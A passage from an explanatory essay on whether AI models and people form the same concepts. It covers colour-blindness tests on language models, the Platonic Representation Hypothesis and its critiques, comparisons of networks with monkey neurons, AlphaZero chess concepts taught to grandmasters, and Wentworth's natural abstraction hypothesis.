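One task was a standard test in which people put 15 coloured caps in order of hue. The pattern of a colour-blind person's mistakes shows whether they are red-blind, green-blind or blue-blind. Chen told each model which type of colour blindness it had and gave it 20 arrangements of the caps for each type. Chen then compared its mistakes with the typical pattern for 39 colour-blind people. Claude produced the right pattern 44 times out of 60, Gemini 37 times and GPT-6 13 times.

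Claude and Gemini were right every time when told that they were green-blind. When told that they were red-blind, Claude was right only 7 times out of 20 and Gemini only twice. When they were wrong, they had usually given the green-blind order again, so they seem to have reproduced the best-known kind of colour blindness. Chen then dropped the description and changed the colours of the caps to show what each type of viewer sees. The three models then scored between 54 and 59.

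When Chen described eyesight so poor that people could only guess what was in the photographs, 14 models still named at least 84% of the objects correctly. Blurring the photographs themselves made all 14 less accurate. Yet when Chen asked Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 to estimate how well people with such eyesight would do, their estimates captured most of the real loss of accuracy, so they had the relevant information but it did not affect how they recognised objects.

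People may have the same weakness. If you asked someone with ordinary vision to sort the caps as a red-blind friend would, they would still see the difference between red and green and have to work out when to ignore it. Chen didn't test people on this, but I expect most would do badly. A description adds to the information a person or a model gets from the picture but can't remove any of it.

### Repeating what sighted people wrote

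The objection that the models only repeat what sighted and hearing people have written is probably wrong about the better results, if it means that the models copy out answers. No web page lists ratings of how different the colours look in 4,278 pairs of hex codes, and the ratings of pitch and consonants were new. GPT-4 must have produced its ratings by combining things it had learned.

The objection is true if it means that the models' knowledge of colour comes from people who can see. In one of Marjieh and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 named the same hex codes in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark blue and light blue. When it answered in Russian, it divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do, which it could have learned only from them. But blind people's ratings of colours also depend on what sighted people say, and that doesn't make their knowledge fake.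 Where information came from is a separate question from whether someone has it and how they organise it. The source may matter more to whether a model's "red" is about the colour at all, which a later section considers.

The objection does limit what these results show about whether different senses lead to the same concepts. People who saw colours in this arrangement had already described it at length, so GPT-4 didn't discover it independently. Even the hex codes depend on human eyes. They use three numbers because most people have three kinds of cone, so a screen can produce most of the colours we see by mixing three lights. Many colours that look different to a creature with four kinds of cone would share a code.

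Researchers could test how much a model learns about colour from descriptions alone by training two models on the same text, with every colour code removed from one copy, much as van Paridon and Lupyan deleted sentences from novels. BERT gives a rough idea of what they might find, because it was trained on books and Wikipedia articles, where such codes are rare. It recovered the broad groups of colours but not the order within them. BERT was much smaller than GPT-4, though, so a larger model might recover much more from the same books and articles.

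## Whether image models and text models arrive at the same representation

A text-only model's knowledge of colour comes from people who can see, while an image model trained without captions learns from photographs alone. If the two still treat the same things as similar, each may have learned something about how the world is arranged. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that they get closer to it as they get larger and learn to do more.

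The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences would be two sets of shadows, and a good enough model could infer the objects from either set.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues argue that models arrive at similar representations mainly because hard tasks have few good solutions. A model that only has to tell day from night can represent a picture in many ways, but far fewer will work if it must also recognise dogs, judge distances and read road signs. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions even when complicated ones would fit their data equally well, which narrows the options further.

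They add a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Suppose a model learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from random moments. It does best if the similarity between its representations of a and b equals, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The value is above zero when a and b occur together more often than coincidence would explain. If 20% of scenes contain a cow and 40% contain grass, coincidence would put both in 8% of scenes. If 16% actually contain both, that is twice as many, so the value is log 2, or about 0.7.

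Suppose that every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and that no two events share a photograph or a sentence. Two photographs will then occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so will two sentences. An image model and a text model will therefore arrive at the same table of similarities without receiving any photograph together with its sentence.

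Real captions leave things out, though. People who write about cows seldom mention the grass. If 20% of captions mention cows, 10% mention grass and 2% mention both, the overlap is what chance predicts, and a text model will find no connection. Blind people can miss the colour of bananas for the same reason, because people seldom mention it. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs limits how far the models can agree.

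### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the k other pictures that the image model placed nearest to it. They then found the k captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The mutual nearest-neighbour score for picture i is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

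score(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

The top line is the number of items in both lists, and the overall score is the average over all the pictures. Here is an invented example with k = 3.

| Picture | Nearest for the image model | Nearest for the text model | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel asleep on a sofa | cat on a sofa, wolf, baby in a cot | wolf, cat on a sofa, sheep | 2 | 0.67 |
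| Bus | lorry, tram, caravan | tram, caravan, lorry | 3 | 1 |
| Solar eclipse | full moon, street lamp, coin | comet, observatory, full moon | 1 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.67. The order within each list doesn't matter, so the bus has the maximum score. Guessing would give a score of about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of pictures.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so guessing would have scored about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten neighbours. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with most of the difference still to be explained. They found a similar trend among 78 image models, where those that did well on more of 19 tasks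 represented pictures in more similar ways.

### Fifteen million pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree because the set contains no better matches. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test on larger and larger sets of pictures and captions, using one image model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLlama. As the set grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

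The spaniel in the table can lose its match in a larger collection, like the car and its caption in the first section. The closest items in the image model may be three other dogs asleep on sofas, while the closest in the text model are three captions about spaniels running or swimming.

Some fall in agreement was likely even between models that agree well, because picking the same ten pictures out of 15 million is harder than picking the same ten out of 1,024. But agreement fell far less when the researchers compared two image models or two language models in the same way. Image and text models also kept their level of agreement when k was always 1% of the collection, which is about ten pictures out of 1,024 but 150,000 out of 15 million. The original test had therefore measured whether the models agreed about broad kinds of thing.

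Short captions might explain the disagreement about detail. To check this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of different lengths for photographs from 1,000 categories. They then correlated the models' tables of distances, as in the first section. Image models agreed with one another at about 0.82 to 0.95. Agreement between image and text models reached only 51–58% of that level, and it stopped improving once captions were 100 to 250 words long. Agreement between image and text models was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three broadest dimensions along which each model's representations varied, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the finer dimensions back.

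They conclude that both kinds of model represent the detail consistently but organise it differently, and that this difference explains the remaining gap. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a five-hundred-word caption contains everything an image model uses. Even a caption that long about a spaniel may not describe the position of its ears. One of their results also fits the conclusion less well. Within a single category, agreement between image and text models was 77–85% of that between image models, a smaller shortfall than for the whole collection.

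Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models still agree more with image models. They tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. The newer models scored higher than the old ones on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but their agreement with the image model DINOv2 levelled off. The link between higher scores and greater agreement partly held on tests closer to predicting the next word.

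### How alike unrelated models look

Some measures of similarity give high scores even to models that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. If each model describes 1,024 pictures with several thousand numbers per picture, some patterns in those numbers will match by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 768 chances of a high score if one model has 32 layers and the other has 24. Larger models usually have more numbers and more layers, so their scores can rise even if their representations are not becoming more alike.

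The remedy is to shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, repeat the whole analysis many times, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. If the original score s is above τ, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero. For example, if τ is 0.30 and the real captions score 0.44, the corrected score is 0.14/0.70, or 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' whole tables of similarities between items. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and how good the language model was from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not rise steadily with model size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but the models matched only in which items were neighbours, not in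 how far apart the neighbours were. The researchers propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which says that models converge on which items are neighbours.

They call this local agreement, but they used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which Koepke and colleagues point out is the coarse setting again. Together, the two studies therefore support a fairly modest conclusion. Image and text representations agree about broad kinds of thing, and this agreement increased as language models improved, at least up to a point.

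Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give another reason to distrust uncorrected scores. They compared language models using CKA. In one test, models with random, untrained connections scored 0.86, while trained ones scored 0.61.

### Cleaner captions

The trend may have levelled off because many of Wikipedia's captions are short and say little about what is in the picture. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on several collections of captions. They correlated each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its agreement with a newer image model, DINOv3.

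| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short, written by a machine | 0.26 |
| From Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

With good captions, more knowledgeable language models still agree more with image models. This trend persisted after drastic cuts to the detailed captions, so their length isn't the main reason for it. The trend also appeared with a test of science questions, but not reliably with a test of school mathematics, where knowing what things look like helps less.

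Good captions also raised the nearest-neighbour score above 0.3, about twice the highest score in the original study. Two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so their main results also concern broad categories and are compatible with the disagreement about detail among millions of pictures.

They also found that separately trained image and text models scored higher than CLIP, a model trained on pictures together with their captions. The score compares how pictures are arranged among themselves with how captions are arranged among themselves, rather than measuring how well one can translate between pictures and words. CLIP is very good at finding the caption that belongs to a picture, but it can put a picture close to its caption without making the two arrangements match in detail.

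### Asking a text model to see

A text model's arrangement of captions isn't fixed either. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* describes an experiment with Qwen3-32B, a text-only model. The researchers gave it a caption, asked it to imagine seeing or hearing the scene, and let it generate roughly 128 tokens (words or parts of words). They used the average of its internal states over those tokens as its representation of the caption.

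Asking the language model to see made its representations agree more with those of an image model and less with those of a model trained on sounds. Asking it to hear had the opposite effect. One caption was just the name of a Thai-style dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without any instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours in the model's representation included a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. When asked to see, the model described fried rice and omelette, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food.

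The instruction made this difference only when the model wrote something, so the effect seems to come from the description it wrote. Removing the sensory words from that description lowered the agreement, but adding random visual words to the captions also lowered it, which means the details had to suit the scene.

The model used what it had learned from text to fill in what such a dish usually looks like, without any new information about the pictures. This moved the dish from among Asian institutions to among meals. At least some of the gap between image and text models therefore depends on what the text model is attending to at the time. A person sorting the same captions would also group them differently if told to think about meals instead of geography.

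### Turning one model's space into another's

We can test whether two models have similar arrangements by transferring a representation from one to the other and seeing whether it works there. Suppose one model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn anticlockwise takes the first pair to the second. If the first model represents "elephant" as (0, −1), we can use the same turn to predict that the second represents it as (1, 0), even though we worked out the turn from only "dog" and "cat". A rotation keeps every distance and angle the same. A general linear map can also stretch the space, so it can connect arrangements that are less alike.

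Earlier researchers had used linear maps to connect image models to language models, which could then caption pictures. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether a rotation would be enough, and whether it would carry over a word's effects as well as its position. For each word, they calculated the direction of change in a model's internal state that would most increase the model's chance of producing that word. They fitted the rotation between two models on 1,446 words, then tested it on held-out words.

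In one test, researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. They rotated this difference and added it to the internal states that Qwen3-VL, a model trained on images and text, had formed from a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant. When the picture showed two dogs side by side and the researchers altered the internal states for only one half, Qwen3-VL reported the new animal or object in that half alone in 92% of tests. These tests used four language models, three of them text-only. A rotation calculated from wrongly paired words never had this effect. When asked about the object's other visible features, Qwen3-VL gave answers that suited the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without the change.

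Part of the effect was probably a general tendency to say the new object's name, since Qwen3-VL named it 26% of the time even when the picture was plain grey. Qwen3-VL had also learned from pictures and captions together, so its image processing had already adapted to language.

Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received any text and had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Rotating a word's direction from a language model into a classifier made the right category about twenty times as likely relative to the others, and the reverse also worked. All 437 pairs of models showed some effect both ways, but it was only 20–23% as strong as using the receiving model's own direction. As before, the broad category carried over better than the detail. About two thirds of the effect also went to related categories, so a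 push towards one breed of dog raised the scores of other breeds.

### Molyneux's question for machines

The rotation depended on 1,446 words that the researchers had already paired. Molyneux's man had no such list. Researchers have also tried to match image models with text models unsupervised, without any paired examples. These models have never received a picture together with its caption, so they are somewhat like the person Held and colleagues wondered about, who never sees and touches the same thing at once.

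Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. For each category, they averaged an image model's representations of all the pictures and a language model's representations of several phrases naming it. A program then looked for the pairing of image and text categories that best matched the distances between categories in one model to those in the other. Guessing gets one of the ten categories right on average. The best image model, DINOv2, got 80% right on one set of pictures and 100% on a sharper set, and most of the other image models beat guessing.

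The results got worse with more categories. The researchers found groups of up to about 40 categories that the program matched well, but they had used the correct pairing to choose groups on which the two models already agreed. The same accuracy would be unlikely with 40 categories picked at random. The researchers mention abstract ideas, symmetrical arrangements and the number of possible pairings as obstacles. In the ten-category task, programs that found only a fairly good fit often did little better than guessing, so finding the best fit was essential.

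The program had a lot of help in this version of the task because someone had already sorted the photographs into cats and dogs. When it had to sort photographs into ten groups itself before matching the groups to names, the best combination of models named 51% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, removed the categories and matched pictures to captions without using any known correct pairs. Their method sorts the pictures into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30, then matches the two sets by how the clusters are arranged. It uses this rough match to find a rotation between the two spaces, then improves the rotation by repeatedly pairing pictures with captions and recalculating it.

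Each picture's score was the percentage of captions that ended up closer to it than its own caption did. Guessing would give 50%. The average over 21 combinations of models was 15.4%, so a picture's own caption would rank about 155th out of 1,000 on average. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, the figure is 0.06%. The same method, applied to two text models, matched almost every text to its exact partner.

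The method therefore gets the kind of scene right but usually misses the particular picture. When the researchers used it to turn captions into new images, the images tended to show the right sort of thing but lacked the details. A few correct pairs helped a lot, as they did for Goldstone and Rogosky's program. With 20 pairs, the method matched or beat five of seven rival methods that had 1,000 pairs.

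If the machine's task were Molyneux's, the answer would be a partial yes. The newly sighted man could tell that one thing on the table was an animal and the other a vehicle, but would often mix up two vehicles. He would also need to have seen many things first, because the image models had learned from a great many pictures. He would need a few correct pairs to check his answers, because according to Schnaus and colleagues there is no reliable way yet to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to match. Huh and colleagues answer Molyneux's question in a footnote, saying that the man would fail at first but learn quickly.

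### The world, or the people who describe it

An image model and a text model could agree because both have learned about the same world, or because people selected the data both learned from. People often photograph and write about weddings, dogs and sunsets, but seldom the underside of a table. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry, that researchers tend to build and keep the models that behave most like people.

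The agreement doesn't depend on captions written for the test pictures. Schnaus and colleagues also matched pictures from one collection with captions from another, so no picture had a correct caption. When they tested the resulting map on pictures that did have captions, the average figure rose from 15.4% to 23.6%, which is worse but still far better than guessing. But both collections consisted of scenes that someone had thought worth recording.

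People's choices can explain why both models represent dogs well and the undersides of tables poorly, but they don't so easily explain why both put dogs nearer to wolves than to buses. DINOv2 learned from photographs without any labels, so it puts dogs near wolves because they look similar. In an example that involves even less description, Huh and colleagues counted which colours occur near one another in small photographs. From these counts alone, they recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours that people perceive and that language models learn from text.

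A text model's representation is harder to separate from people's own, because the model learned about dogs and wolves, as it did about colours, from people who could see them. Comparing it with an image model's is therefore more like comparing a letter from someone who stood in a street with a photograph of that street than like comparing two observers with different senses. If the letter and the photograph agree, there was probably a street, but the letter's description is based on what a sighted person noticed.

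Human categories matter more for some kinds of agreement than for others. Murphy and Brostow found that their rotation linked language models to classifiers, which had learned 1,000 categories that people chose and named, but did not link them in the same way to DINOv2, which had learned none. Yet DINOv2 was the easiest model to match by the distances between categories. Photographs seem to be enough for a model to learn which things look alike, but it may have to learn people's categories before it uses those similarities as a language model does.

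Even if the agreement came entirely from the world, it wouldn't show what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem of Fodor's. A state that occurs when a model receives a picture of a dog also occurs with a certain pattern of light and dark, and with a few badly lit horses. It could stand for dogs, for the pattern, or for dogs and badly lit horses together. Two models can share such a state and make the same mistakes, but their agreement doesn't show which of these the state stands for. Landau and Keren think researchers would have to find out what the rest of the model uses the state for. Until then, the evidence shows only that large models develop similar useful structures.

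Ramidi and Scharp accept that models with different inputs share a good deal of structure, but they reject the Platonic reading. On that reading, the models converge on reality, understood as a pattern of probabilities over events. Ramidi and Scharp object that this pattern isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The objection seems too quick, because two maps of a coastline can become more alike by both becoming more accurate, even though the coastline isn't a map. However, two maps may also be alike because they were copied from the same earlier map, and text models similarly learn from descriptions by people who have already seen the world. A better test would compare models trained on data that don't come from human descriptions, which researchers have tried with models of molecules.

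## Machines that see the same pictures as people but use different features

Most of the systems compared so far had different inputs, so they were likely to differ somewhere. But a person and an image classifier can be given the same photograph. If they still rely on different features of it, a difference in modality can't be the only reason representations differ.

People and image classifiers never have perfectly matched inputs, because people have spent years walking around things and picking them up, while most classifiers have learned only from still pictures. In a test, though, both get the same picture.

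### Elephant skin on a cat

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always called this a cat, while networks tended to call it an elephant. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50, a widely used network, about 22%.

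Training on labelled photographs does little to make a network prefer shape over texture. Wrinkled grey skin is a good sign of an elephant, and a network can detect it in almost any patch of the animal without locating the trunk. When the researchers repainted the training pictures in random styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the same kind of network learned to classify by shape. This kind of network can therefore represent shape, but it can learn to label ordinary photographs without relying on it.

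Some newer networks are much closer to people. In 2023 ViT-22B, a far larger network from Google, went by shape 87% of the time. *Vision gap*, a 2026 DT Next article by researchers in visual perception, still warns that many systems would mistake a hairless Sphynx cat for an elephant, though it doesn't name any of these systems. It attributes the problem to narrow training, which rewards a network for giving the right label but not for learning how cats and elephants relate to anything else. One remedy it describes is to also train networks on people's judgements of similarity, so that they place a cat closer to a dog than to an elephant.

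### Patterns that people can't see

Researchers had also found that they could make a network call a dog a cat by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this happened because the networks were using patterns that really do predict the label, rather than because they were malfunctioning. Unlike texture, the patterns they described are invisible to people.

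To test this, they altered each picture in a collection very slightly, until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, and then labelled the picture with that category. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, since an obvious dog might be labelled "cat" or "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, in a test with ten categories. It must have learned most of this from the tiny changes, so the changes contained some real information about cats and ships. Ordinary photographs contain the same information, but human vision doesn't use it.

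Researchers can discourage a network from using such patterns by training it on altered pictures with the correct labels. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that networks trained this way were better than ordinary ones at predicting the responses of neurons in V1, the first visual area of a monkey's cortex. So the patterns people can't see may account for part of the difference between networks and brains.

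### From neurons to networks

Researchers usually test how well a network matches a brain by showing both the same pictures and fitting a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's units. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Muzellec and Kar also predicted the network's units from the neurons. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area important for recognising objects.

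SciTechDaily reports that the researchers used 1,320 natural photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of thing, including bears, chairs and planes. They used another 300 images showing the same things as outlines, simplified drawings or artworks to test whether the results depended on the style of picture.

The best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but they often contained units whose responses could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the predictions worked about equally well in both directions.

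Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) measured the gap in a type of network known to have a large one. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, they report that neurons explained only 12% of the variation in that network's units.

### How a good prediction can hide a difference

Suppose a network has one unit for round things and one for furry things, and a neuron responds only to roundness.

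| Picture | Round unit | Furry unit | Neuron (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Billiard ball | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Brick | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The network predicts the neuron perfectly, because the neuron's response is always 5 plus 15 times the round unit, and the formula can ignore the furry unit. In the other direction, the neuron predicts the round unit perfectly but can't predict the furry one at all, since it responds equally to a tennis ball and a billiard ball. The average is 100% from network to neuron and 50% from neuron to network. If the network had nine units like the furry one, the averages would be 100% and 10%, and a researcher who tested only the first direction would think the match was perfect.

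Real networks have thousands of units for the formula to draw on. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* notes that this flexibility can make very different models look equally consistent with the data, and recommends testing them on pictures for which their predictions conflict. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose treating a model as if it were another animal. Researchers would predict the brain from the model and the model from the brain, using only the kinds of formula they need to predict one real animal's brain from another's.

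Researchers can record only a tiny sample of a monkey's neurons, so the features that seemed to be missing in the reverse test might be in neurons that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys partly answers this worry, because similarly small samples predicted each other about equally well. But the features could still be in other parts of the brain, such as earlier visual areas that respond to texture.

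The formulas are also linear, so they can miss information that a neuron carries in a more complicated form. Thobani and colleagues found that even for two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, linear formulas predicted one copy's middle layers from the other's only moderately well. The predictions improved a lot once the researchers allowed for the curve that each unit applies to its total input. But this problem should weaken predictions in both directions, so it doesn't easily explain a gap that is mostly in one direction.

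### The features that brains and networks share

In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, an earlier summary of the research, Muzellec and Kar (2025) described recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and found the asymmetry in four network designs. The designs ranged from AlexNet (2012) to the Vision Transformer (2020), so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. The tenth of units that best matched the neurons were better than the worst-matched tenth at predicting how well both macaques and people could tell the objects apart.

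This suggests that people and monkeys recognise objects mainly by the features they share with networks. A less interesting possibility is that the best-matched units carry the clearest information about which object is in the picture, and so would help to predict the behaviour of any animal that recognises objects well.

Making a network better at predicting neurons can make the asymmetry worse. According to *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, a summary of a talk on this work, larger networks and networks trained harder on a single task predicted neurons better, but neurons predicted those networks less well. Training on several tasks that matter to animals improved prediction in both directions.

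Kostousov and colleagues also reduced the gap, by training their network to concentrate its variation in fewer dimensions. They used no brain data in training, yet the share of the network's variation that neurons could explain rose from 12% to 29%. They describe the loss in how well the network predicts the neurons as modest. However, their combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%, which implies that this prediction fell from at least 45% to about 33%. The neurons may explain more of the network partly because it has fewer features of its own left to predict.

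### Brain-like parts that do little of the work

Even when part of a model resembles a brain, the model may not depend much on that part. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied this in 17 language models, using patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers recorded people's brain activity from the scalp and tracked their eyes while they looked at rows of icons. The models received words or symbols in the same patterns instead of the icons.

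An attention head is a part of a language model that controls which earlier words the model draws on at each step, and a large model has thousands of them. The researchers compared how alike eight patterns were in each head's activity with how alike they were in signals from the front of people's heads, and scored each attention head on how closely the two matched. They also scored each attention head on how much it contributed to the right answer. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

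They then switched off heads in order of each score and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number at random.

| Heads switched off first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contributed most to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those most like the brain signals | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

So the brain-like heads contributed to performance, but much less than the heads that contributed most. Some heads attended to the odd one out in a sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA, where people also tended to look. Switching off 800 of these heads in one model lowered its accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas switching off 800 heads at random usually lowered it to below 50%.

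In five of the eight patterns, the odd one out is also the right answer, so people may have looked at it for either reason. The heads that contributed most also attended to the odd one out in those five patterns, so attending to the right place doesn't show that a head helps to solve the task. The study used only one kind of brain signal, which partly reflects how people look at the icons as well as how they reason about them. A head may also seem unimportant because other heads can do the same job.

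These results are compatible with the finding that shared visual features predict behaviour better. Muzellec and Kar predicted how well people and monkeys do a task, while Pinier and colleagues measured what a model needs in order to do one.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

People probably can't learn to use patterns in photographs that they can't see. Chess is a fairer test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because a player can see the whole board. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its internal states.

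Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a direction in AlphaZero's internal space. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for a v that satisfied

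v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is AlphaZero's internal state in the continuation it chose and z⁻ is its state in one it rejected. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. A v found in this way measures something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the condition.)

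Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or something true of only one position. The researchers therefore kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero using examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, which were never explained to them.

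| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%, where "correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to push a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first,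 and two out of four after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

The study had only four players and about 50 puzzles at each stage, so its results are a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. To check for general improvement in a student network, the researchers trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less than examples of the concept. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They had also selected concepts that they could teach to a network, so the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

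Still, the experiment is evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar concept without a definition of it. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, yet the players improved after studying a few examples. Their familiarity with the underlying ideas probably helped. Every strong player knows about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, and AlphaZero's chess differs from human chess mainly in combining these ideas in unusual ways and giving less weight to how much each piece is worth. The grandmasters also had the same board, rules and pieces as AlphaZero, so they could check each of its plans themselves.

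## Whether the world forces the same concepts on observers with different senses

Observers with different senses get different signals from the same world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks sharing a world is enough to give them many of the same concepts, provided they are capable enough. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a discrete set of short summaries that help to predict things far away, and that a wide variety of learners will find and use them. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a similar idea about neural networks, but Wentworth's covers any kind of mind and is more specific about what the shared concepts would be.

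### The temperature of a gas

You can predict how hard a litre of air pushes on its container from the volume, the number of molecules and the temperature, without knowing the position and velocity of each of its roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Each molecule collides billions of times a second, and every collision magnifies any small uncertainty about its path, so the details of that path soon become useless for predicting anything further away. The total energy remains useful because collisions pass energy around without destroying it, and temperature reflects how much each molecule has on average.

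In symbols, let X be the full details of the gas, f(X) a summary of them, and Y something some distance away. The summary keeps everything relevant to Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

which means that someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows all the details. A summary is a good candidate for a natural abstraction if it does this for many different things. Temperature helps to predict the reading on a thermometer, how fast a puddle dries, and the note of an organ pipe, which rises as the air warms. A creature that could hear but not feel warmth might therefore discover temperature from organ pipes.

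Wentworth calls natural abstractions "discrete", meaning that there are gaps between them. Two people's intuitive ideas of snow can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount, because there is no other natural abstraction right next to snow. He thinks this is why people can learn what a word means from a few examples.

*Natural Latents* (2025) proves that one observer's concept is sure to translate into another's if it meets two conditions, and that no weaker conditions guarantee this. Temperature meets both for the air in two corners of a sealed room. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one corner by examining the other, and you could work out the temperature from either corner alone. But the proof assumes that the two observers already make the same predictions about the same observations. It doesn't show that an observer who predicts sounds and one who predicts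 sights will ever reach that agreement.

### Two cameras and a game with 36 squares

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on an online forum, argues that minds that share concepts do so almost entirely because they are alike. Suppose two systems with the same goals explore the same place, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The second would probably have no concept of blue. Few people would count this against Wentworth's hypothesis, because the camera obviously causes the difference. The same applies to a more extreme case, a person who can only smell.

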